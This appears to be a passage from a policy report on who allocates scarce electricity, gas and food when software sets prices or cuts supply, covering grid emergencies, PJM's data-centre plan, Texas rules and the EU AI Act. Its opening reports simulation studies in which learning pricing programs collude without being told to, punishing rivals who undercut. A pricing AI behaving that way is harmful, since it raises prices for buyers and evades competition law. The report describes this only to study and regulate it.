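1. The program looks at the prices that both sellers charged last time.
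2. It usually picks the price with the highest score in that situation, and sometimes tries one at random.
3. It sees its profit and adjusts the score, counting both this profit and the profits it can expect afterwards.

The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. With four sellers, the figure was still 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This pattern makes undercutting unprofitable, much as a human cartel does.

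The programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. If they set one price an hour, that would take 97 years, but at one a second it would take ten days. A company could also train its program in a simulator first. However, the simulated market was very stable, with the same rivals and costs throughout, and a gas market hit by a war would not give a program such stable conditions to learn in.

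In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji also used simulation, but studied traders instead of shops. Their programs have private information about an asset's value and learn to trade on it less aggressively than competitors would. In some conditions, they do this by punishing a rival that trades too much. In others, every program learns from a few bad results to avoid aggressive trading, and they all profit from this shared mistake. Prices become less accurate, though not necessarily higher, so an importer would find it harder to tell from the price of wheat how scarce it is.

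The best real-market evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used changes in pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted pricing software after 2017. Margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations that had local competitors. Where there were only two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. This is consistent with the software learning to collude, but the researchers could not see the software or prove that it had learned anything.

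The Commission's task force reviewed the published research and reached no conclusion about wholesale gas. It distinguishes learned collusion, in which programs come to collude without communicating, from two simpler dangers. Companies can use software to carry out a deal they have already made, or they can all buy the same program, which then coordinates them. Existing competition law covers explicit deals much better than it covers learned collusion. No one has yet shown learned collusion in a real grain or gas market.

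### Batteries and generators that bid by software

Electricity prices can change every few minutes, so battery owners commonly leave bidding to software. The program forecasts prices, charges the battery when power is cheap and offers to discharge when it is expensive. In a hypothetical example, the battery charges at $20 per megawatt-hour and loses 15% of the energy in storage, so the owner must sell at about $23.50 to break even. But if the forecast price for 8 p.m. is $300, the program will not sell for $100 at 6 p.m. Waiting is useful because it moves energy to the hour when it is scarcest.

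A high-priced offer from a battery can look like withholding to a market monitor. A company with several power stations may price one of them out of the market so that the others earn more. A battery operator that offers power at $300 at 6 p.m. may be doing the same, or it may be saving the charge for 8 p.m. because it forecasts higher prices then. The monitor has to judge whether the operator believed its forecast, and a wrong forecast does not prove manipulation.

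Monitors have found more automated activity and little sign so far that batteries keep prices high. In Australia, participants changed their bids more often after the market moved to five-minute settlement in 2021, partly because of bidding software. In California, the grid operator's market monitor found that a battery's net revenue per kilowatt fell from about $103 in 2022 to $78 in 2023 and $53 in 2024, whereas successful collusion would normally have kept revenues up. Many new batteries were competing for the same evening peak, and gas prices also fell.

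Spain's regulator did find manipulation by software. In 2024 it sanctioned three companies whose bots had flooded the exchange with orders in 2022 and 2023, though the companies could appeal. According to ACER, most of the orders were allegedly not genuine and did not meet the exchange's requirements. The aim was to slow the exchange's computers, which handled orders in order of arrival, so that the companies' real offers would be first in the queue when extra capacity to trade with France became available. The exchange now ranks the queue by price, so flooding it no longer gets a company an earlier place. The manipulation did not require machine learning, and changing how the queue worked was a better remedy than trying to catch every bot.

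### Price limits, trading halts and caps

A daily limit stops a futures price from moving more than a set amount in one day. In Chicago, the limit for grain widens by half the day after the price closes at the limit. Suppose wheat costs $8 a bushel, the limit is 50 cents and news makes it worth $10. The price can reach $8.50 on the first day, $9.25 on the second and $10 on the third. The delay gives traders time to raise cash for margin payments, but hardly anyone will sell at the permitted price on the first two days, so a miller who urgently needs to hedge cannot. Wheat hit its limit on several days in a row in March 2022.

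A trading halt briefly stops all trading after a sudden price jump. It works best against a faulty program or a brief panic, because people can check what happened before they resume. EU law provides for halts in gas futures. In a 2025 consultation, most respondents, including regulators, opposed them for spot gas, which is delivered almost immediately. Their objection has some merit, because a company that needs gas tonight cannot wait for the market to calm down. But most respondents came from the industry and had their own reasons to oppose new rules.

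Trading halts also depend on people being at work. In August 2026 the US grain trade association NGFA (2026) urged the CFTC to carefully consider the effects of round-the-clock futures trading. A price jump at 3 a.m. on a Sunday could trigger margin calls while a country grain elevator and its bank are closed.

A price cap lowers what buyers pay but does not reduce the shortage, so someone must ration what is left. It can also push trade elsewhere. In early 2023 the EU introduced a cap on gas futures that would apply if the price stayed above €180 per megawatt-hour for three days and well above world prices. According to *OTC share of EU gas derivatives surges to 25%*, private deals outside exchanges had already grown from 15% to 25% of outstanding gas derivatives in a year, and the EU's financial regulator warned that the cap could add to this. The cap expired in January 2025 without being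 triggered, so its effect in a crisis is unknown.

### The Texas price order

Texas officials overrode a pricing formula to make electricity more expensive. The formula added a scarcity charge as spare generation ran low, so that the price would approach the market's cap in an emergency. The cap was $9,000 per megawatt-hour, or $9 for a kilowatt-hour that normally costs a household a few cents. It represented the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing power.

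The formula failed in the storm of February 2021 because it counted disconnected homes as having no demand for power. Suppose customers want 60 gigawatts, generators can supply 48 and utilities cut off 15 gigawatts of demand. The formula counts only the remaining 45 gigawatts of demand, so it shows a surplus of 3. On 15 February the price fell at times to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour while millions of people had no electricity.

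The Public Utility Commission, which regulates the market, concluded that the mechanism was not working and ordered ERCOT to set the price at the cap. It wanted generators to produce more and large industrial users to use less, according to FOX 4's *Texas Supreme Court sides with state regulators hiking prices*. The price stayed at the cap for about four days.

The order was right about the formula, since a price that falls because people have lost power is a bad measure of scarcity. But the high price may not have produced much more electricity. Raising it from $1,200 to $9,000 could not restart a frozen power station, although it may have led some factories to use less.

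The order is hardest to defend in its final hours. ERCOT stopped ordering outages just before midnight on 17 February but kept the price at the cap until the morning of 19 February. The market's independent monitor, Potomac Economics, estimated that these extra hours added $16 billion to costs and recommended correcting the prices. ERCOT said it had wanted to keep generators running and avoid new outages. The monitor had the better argument, because the commission had cited the outages to justify holding the price at the cap. However, the $16 billion is a gross figure, so it includes money that companies that both generated power and sold it to customers would have paid to themselves.

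The commission did not correct the prices, and Luminant, a generator that said it had lost more than a billion dollars, went to court. In March 2023 an appeals court ruled that the commission had exceeded its authority by setting the price at the maximum (The Texas Tribune, 2023). The Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–0 in June 2024 (E&E News, *Court finds Texas was right to max out electricity prices*). It held that the commission had the power to issue the orders and had substantially followed the required procedure (Locke Lord, *Texas Supreme Court Issues Electric Opinion on PUC Orders*, 2024). Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that the regulator was still free to correct the prices but did not have to. The court did not decide whether $9,000 was the right price.

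Texas has since written the override into its rules. ERCOT must now set the price at the cap whenever a shortage forces it to cut off customers, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule too, according to The Texas Lawbook. Raising the price in the next emergency will therefore not require a special order. The cap is now $5,000, The Dallas Express reported, so each hour at the cap will cost buyers a little over half as much as before.

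### An auction in which need provides the money

Feeding America, a US charity network, uses prices to distribute donated food among more than 200 regional food banks, but the ability to pay those prices doesn't depend on income. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue, with little idea of what that food bank already had. It might offer potatoes to a food bank in Idaho, where they are already plentiful. If the food bank refused, the offer went to the next in line, and food could spoil in the meantime.

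Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the replacement and described its effects in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022). Each food bank receives an artificial currency called shares, and those that serve more poor people receive more. Twice a day they make sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each night the system redistributes the spent shares to all food banks according to need. Food banks can save or borrow shares, bid jointly, and earn more shares by offering their own surplus food. A load that nobody wants can have a negative price, so a food bank gains shares by taking it.

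In Weitzman's terms, this removes most of the income effect. If λ were 1 for every household in the severe shortage above, the market would give 8 units to each household with high need and 4 to each with low need, which is the ideal. Letting people sell their ration coupons for dollars would not have this effect, because the rich could buy them up.

Once food banks could choose their food, some spent their shares on a few expensive loads, such as cereal or pasta, while others bought large amounts of cheap food. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Prendergast estimates that dividing food this way raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Donations also grew by more than 100 million pounds, perhaps because donors could count on someone to collect their food quickly.

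Feeding America did not assign food banks to the auction at random, so these estimates come from comparing the periods before and after the change, and other things may have raised donations. The 21% figure also measures value by what food banks were willing to bid, which is a good guide only if their managers know what their clients need.

The bidders are organisations, so the auction cannot show whether a hungry family got a meal. Someone still has to write the formula that allocates the shares, and a food bank whose poor clients the formula undercounts will lose auctions for the same reason a poor household loses in an ordinary market. The method also relies on staff who bid every day and learn what things are worth. A family in a famine or a blackout has no time to learn, and a bad bid could leave it without food or heat that day.

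## What the law says about priority and override

Someone can stop or change almost every allocation described so far, but the law gives that authority mainly to operators and officials. People who lose electricity, water or food can usually only apply for protection beforehand or complain afterwards.

### Five kinds of override

| Override | Who holds it | How fast it works | Can the person affected use it? |
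|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takeover | Control-room staff | Minutes | No |
| Exemption list | Utility or agency, often under a regulator's rules | At once in an emergency, but joining can take weeks | Yes, beforehand |
| Individual appeal | Agency, then a court | Weeks to years | Yes, where one exists |
| Emergency order | Minister or regulator | Hours to days | No, except to challenge it later |
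| Market halt | Exchange or market operator | Seconds to hours | No |

Operator takeover means staff stop the software and do its work themselves, as Duke's staff did in 2022. An exemption list is the only override that can protect a customer as fast as the software acts, because the software skips the listed circuits. But these lists rarely cover individual homes. Texas households can register a resident who depends on electrical medical equipment, but registration does not guarantee them power in an outage.

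An appeal can take account of one family's circumstances, and some courts require a hearing before aid is cut off. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, since the recipient may have nothing to live on while waiting for a decision. No such rule binds the World Food Programme in Lebanon, where it suspended appeals when money ran short.

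Emergency orders let officials set aside the normal rules, as the Texas commission did with its price order. When a market is suspended, someone still has to allocate the supply. In June 2022 AEMO, Australia's grid operator, suspended the national wholesale electricity market for nine days. A run of high prices had triggered a price cap, and many generators had stopped offering power at the capped price, so AEMO ordered them to run.

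### What grid standards require

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory across most of North America. The standard on emergencies, EOP-011, requires transmission operators to have a plan for manual load shedding that works fast enough for the emergency. "Manual" means that a person gives the command, even if software carries it out. The plan must also:

- Keep the circuits for manual cuts separate, as far as possible, from those with automatic under-frequency relays.
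- Avoid, as far as possible, circuits that serve loads essential to the grid itself.
- Identify and prioritise critical gas sites, a lesson from Texas in 2021.

The standard defines "critical" narrowly. It protects gas compressors that keep power stations running, while hospitals depend on state rules and the utility's own list. It also does not require utilities to share outages fairly between neighbourhoods.

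A separate standard, PRC-006, covers the automatic relays. Planners must design them to cope with a sudden generation loss of up to 25% of demand.

Local utilities must obey a grid operator's instruction to cut load unless they physically cannot carry it out. Under one of the two standards that apply, they may also refuse if following the instruction would break the law or endanger people or equipment. Unfairness is not a ground for refusal, but the utility usually decides which of its customers lose power.

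### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

Data centres have turned this division of authority into a dispute over whose electricity should be cut first. PJM, the largest US grid operator, bought 6,623 megawatts less generating capacity than its reliability target for the year from June 2027, and 6,831 megawatts less for the year after, a gap of about 5%. The target includes a safety margin, so missing it makes outages more likely but not certain. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, including 30 gigawatts from data centres.

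In August 2026 PJM (2026) asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to approve a new service for customers of 50 megawatts or more, which is roughly the average use of 40,000 American homes. It would cover those that started up after 1 June 2027 without enough new supply of their own. In a shortage, PJM would normally have taken these steps:

1. Use all the generation on offer, then curtail exports and customers with interruptible service.
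2. Tell local utilities to cut load by up to the amount that new large customers had not covered with new supply.
3. Call on customers who are paid to reduce their use.
4. Have other customers with backup generators switch to them.
5. Order ordinary load shedding, which affects households.

For example, a 300-megawatt data centre with contracts for 200 megawatts of new generation would have 100 megawatts uncovered. PJM could ask the local utility for up to 100 megawatts at the second step. The data centre could run on its own backup generators, and would receive up to half the penalty rate for suppliers who fail to deliver, unless it waived payment.

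The sequence was only a default, because PJM's dispatchers may take emergency steps in whatever order they think reliability requires. A household could not have relied on every data centre being cut first.

### The case for and against

PJM argued that new data centres were causing the shortage and could avoid the cuts by bringing new supply. The data centres would also get connected before that supply existed, which many of them wanted. PJM said in its leaflet *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) that the plan would free generation for other customers and lower households' risk of outages.

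The plan resembled seniority in river water rights, where the newest users lose water first. However, a data centre can pay for a new power station, whereas a farm with a junior right usually cannot add water to the river.

US law allows a grid operator to treat customers differently if their situations really differ. PJM cited the size of data centres, how quickly they arrive and FERC's description of large loads as a separate category. These points support special rules for large customers better than special rules for new ones. PJM's filing quotes its market monitor, which blamed the shortfall on existing data centres as well as new ones. Under the plan, a data centre that opened in May 2027 would be spared the early cuts, while an identical one next door that opened in July would face them. PJM denied singling customers out by size or age, but its definition used both.

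The best argument for a cut-off date is that companies that have not yet built can still respond to the rule. Cutting supply to older data centres first might be just as fair, but would encourage less new supply.

PJM also relied on FERC's earlier acceptance of a plan from the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, that lets large customers connect early if they accept interruptions until enough supply or new lines are in place. FERC had also let PJM curtail some data centres next to power stations before calling on paid volunteers, partly because the data centres would not be paying for generating capacity. In these cases, low priority comes with a service that the customer has chosen to buy, whereas PJM's plan would have applied to every new large customer without enough supply.

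In an investment newsletter, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, Gayed (2026) argues on economic grounds that PJM was right about the shortage but chose the wrong remedy. A cap held the price in PJM's latest capacity auction to $325 per megawatt-day, while a simulation without the cap gave about $555. Only 525 megawatts of new generation and upgrades cleared. He has a point about investment, but higher prices cannot produce many new power stations by the summer of 2027, and PJM still needs a rule for who loses power until they open.

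In June 2026, PJM's members voted on eleven alternative proposals, and none won two-thirds support. The market monitor had wanted a queue that would keep large customers off the grid until there was enough supply and transmission for them, RTO Insider reported, but FERC denied its complaint in March. A queue would avoid the question of who is cut first, but data centres would have to wait, perhaps for years.

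### Why the regulator rejected it

On 9 October 2026, in docket ER26-3515-000, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan. It accepted only the 50-megawatt definition of a large load and a registry of such customers. PJM may file a new version.

The main reason was jurisdiction. FERC regulates wholesale power and transmission between states, while the states regulate retail sales. In passages that Gayed quotes, FERC objected that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

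PJM had tried to avoid this problem. Its orders would have specified only an area and a number of megawatts, and utilities would have chosen which customers to cut under plans approved by their states. That accurately describes how the control room would have operated, but PJM's plan also placed conditions on data centres, and the filing described the states' role as ensuring that data centres, not households, lost power. This left the states able to choose the method but with little control over the result, so FERC's objection seems sound.

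Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that the plan "may be discriminatory". FERC's conclusion was narrower than some headlines implied. PJM had not shown parts of the plan to be reasonable and free of undue discrimination, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, a law firm's summary. A better-justified plan might therefore pass that test, but would still have to deal with the limits on federal authority.

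### What the states may do instead

According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the ruling leaves the issue largely to the states. PJM covers all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia, so the order of cuts could vary by state. Suppose PJM has to cut 200 megawatts of demand in Virginia and 200 in Ohio. If only Virginia requires data centres to be cut first, households in Ohio might lose power while those in Virginia keep it.

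Virginia's utility regulator and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, say they will draft model rules for states by 1 February 2027. Their proposal would cut power to designated large customers, or make them use their backup generators, after PJM has called on the customers it pays to cut their use voluntarily but before broad load shedding. PJM wanted new data centres to be cut before those volunteers. Both versions would cut households last, but the joint proposal would interrupt data centres less often and give them less reason to bring new supply.

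FERC had also ordered six grid operators in June to show that their rules for connecting large loads were adequate or to propose changes. According to the law firm White & Case, it claimed no new authority and left retail sales to the states. The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and generators together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible use, rules for customers that bring their own supply, and clearer costs. Better planning could make shortages rarer, but PJM's joint review does not determine whose power is cut when one happens.

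NERC has asked FERC for permission to register the owners and operators of large computing sites because of concerns about the sites' electrical behavior. Registration would let reliability standards apply to these companies. It would not by itself require them to obey a grid operator's orders to cut load, because the current standards put that duty on utilities and other grid companies.

### Emergency orders from the Energy Department

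Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the US Energy Secretary, unlike FERC, may declare an emergency and order companies to generate or deliver electricity. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.

On 18 May 2026 the department let PJM curtail data centres and other large customers, but only those with backup generators and only as a last resort before rolling blackouts, according to Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026). An emergency order can therefore temporarily allow something close to what FERC would not accept as a standing rule.

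Backup generators mostly burn diesel, and PJM's filing describes emergency orders that let the generators exceed their permit limits. People who live near a data centre may then keep their power but breathe more exhaust.

People can challenge an emergency order only after it takes effect. In August 2025 the Department of Energy declared an emergency in the PJM region and kept two units of the Eddystone power station available. Consumer advocates and public interest groups asked for a rehearing on 26 September. On 28 October the department gave notice that their requests were automatically denied because it had not ruled on them in time. It later revised its reasoning but reached the same result.

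The bill may also take time to settle. TransAlta, which had to keep a coal unit in Washington State available under a similar order, asked FERC to approve a way to recover its costs. FERC refused again on 19 October 2026, though the company may try once more.

### Texas gave itself the power

Texas faces less of this conflict because most of its grid lies outside FERC's authority over rates, so one legislature can regulate both the grid operator and retail customers. Under Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, customers of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during load shedding. Critical gas sites and certain critical industrial customers are exempt.

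The law also lets ERCOT require large customers to start their backup generators or reduce their use just before load shedding. ERCOT must first have used most of its other options, and it must give reasonable notice. A separate programme will pay large customers who volunteer to reduce their use when given at least a day's notice.

The Texas law mainly makes it possible to disconnect large customers. It does not guarantee that every data centre will lose power before any home does. It still solves a practical problem that PJM's plan left to others, because a utility can't follow a rule to cut off data centres first if it has no way to disconnect them.

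### Households first in European gas law

Under European gas law, priority for households can apply across borders. A 2017 EU regulation classes households as protected customers. If one country cannot supply its households, a neighbour may have to reduce deliveries to its own industry and send the gas across the border, in return for payment.

This rule suits gas better than electricity. Large factories have their own gas connections, whereas a factory and a thousand homes may depend on the same electrical switch. Pipelines also hold some gas, so a shortage usually develops over hours or days. Homes that lose gas are slow to reconnect, since technicians may have to check each one before the supply comes back on.

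### How the EU AI Act treats utilities and aid

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They also include AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce or withdraw it.

Under the Act, a safety component of a utility protects people or equipment but is not needed for the network to function. The Act gives water pressure monitoring as an example. AI that chose which circuits to disconnect to prevent a blackout would probably qualify, but AI that only forecast demand might not, unless a bad forecast could endanger people.

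The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the person in charge can understand its limits, notice faults, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. That person must also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

The system must record events automatically, and both the supplier and the user must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is long enough for an inquiry into one evening's outage, but it may be too short for disputes like the one over water in California's Delta, where the board took fifteen months to answer a petition.

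A family that loses a benefit because of a high-risk AI system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before using such a system. Neither rule covers the utility systems on the list, so a household that loses heat in January because of one would have no right under the Act to an explanation.

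The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for both groups. Systems in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The Act does little for families in Lebanon or Jordan because it mainly covers AI sold or used in the EU. WFP has its headquarters in Rome, but as a UN agency it has immunity from legal proceedings.

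### Which systems are not AI under the Act

The EU AI Act applies only to software that infers from its input how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. It excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines from February 2025 also exclude basic data processing, simple statistical forecasts and some established optimisation methods.

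| System | AI under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Ranked list of circuits | No |
| California's water spreadsheet | No |
| Categorical score with weights chosen by people | No |
| Standard optimiser that meets a load target | Probably not |
| Poverty score from an ordinary regression | Disputed |
| Poverty score from a random forest | Yes |
| Controller that learned which circuits to cut | Yes |

The regression is a difficult case because it learns its weights from data, but the guidelines list linear regression among the methods that may fall outside the legal definition of AI. They also exclude some machine learning that only speeds up an established optimisation method. A utility could therefore argue that the definition does not cover a neural network like the one Zhou and colleagues built, which predicts the binding limits of a load-shedding problem.

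Most systems now in use would thus escape the high-risk duties, although a family that wrongly loses its food suffers the same harm whether the error comes from a regression or a random forest. One reason to regulate the simpler systems less is that anyone who has a fixed list or formula can check it by hand. That reason doesn't apply when the formula is secret, as the weights in Jordan's cash programme are.

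The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, fills part of the gap. It generally bars decisions with serious effects on a person that are based solely on automated processing, whether or not the software counts as AI. Where it allows such decisions, it usually requires a way to request human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a poverty score that an official always follows. The law would seldom help with load shedding, because a utility that disconnects a circuit is not evaluating anyone's personal data.

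### Can one person check hundreds of choices?

During the Duke emergency, one of the company's utilities took 13 minutes to go from the order to the first cut, which disconnected roughly 234 circuits. Someone who spent all of that time checking the list would have had about 3.3 seconds per circuit.

An operator with three seconds per circuit can't judge whether it serves a nursing home with a broken backup generator, but can check the total, stop the whole plan or look at a few exceptions. If the software flagged only the ten circuits that had changed since the last approved plan, the operator could spend over a minute on each. But flags depend on the utility's records, so the Texas operators who cut off gas sites would have seen no warning for sites that had never registered.

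The right to stop the whole plan is also of limited use. If the grid is 400 megawatts short, an operator who rejects the software's plan must quickly find another 400 megawatts or risk a much larger blackout. Human oversight is therefore meaningful only if staff have a second plan ready and have practised carrying it out.

Food aid allows far more time for human review, so money becomes the main limit. WFP assessed 97,100 Lebanese households for one parcel programme. Five minutes of human review for each would take about 8,100 hours, or five months for ten full-time staff. Reviewing every household may be too expensive, but staff could still review a random sample or the households close to the cut-off.

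### Review before, during and after

Review before an emergency gives the most people a chance to change the outcome. FERC stopped PJM's plan almost eight months before it could have cut anyone off, and companies, states and consumer groups could all comment. A city could open its list of critical sites to early review too, by publishing the criteria and letting clinics and care homes apply in the spring. However, people seldom study a rule that has not yet hurt them, and early reviewers cannot foresee which lines or power stations will fail.

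During a power shortage, the operator handles any review, which is mainly useful for catching gross errors, such as a plan that cuts twice the necessary load. Droughts and food programmes move more slowly, so an agency can also hear urgent cases while they last. A six-week appeal is almost useless to a family with no other food unless its rations continue until the appeal is decided.

After a shortage, investigators have time to examine every choice the software made, if the logs survive and record the options it rejected as well as those it chose. They can correct the priority list for next time. A court can award money if the law allows it, but MISO's rules don't provide for such a payment after an outage like the one in New Orleans.
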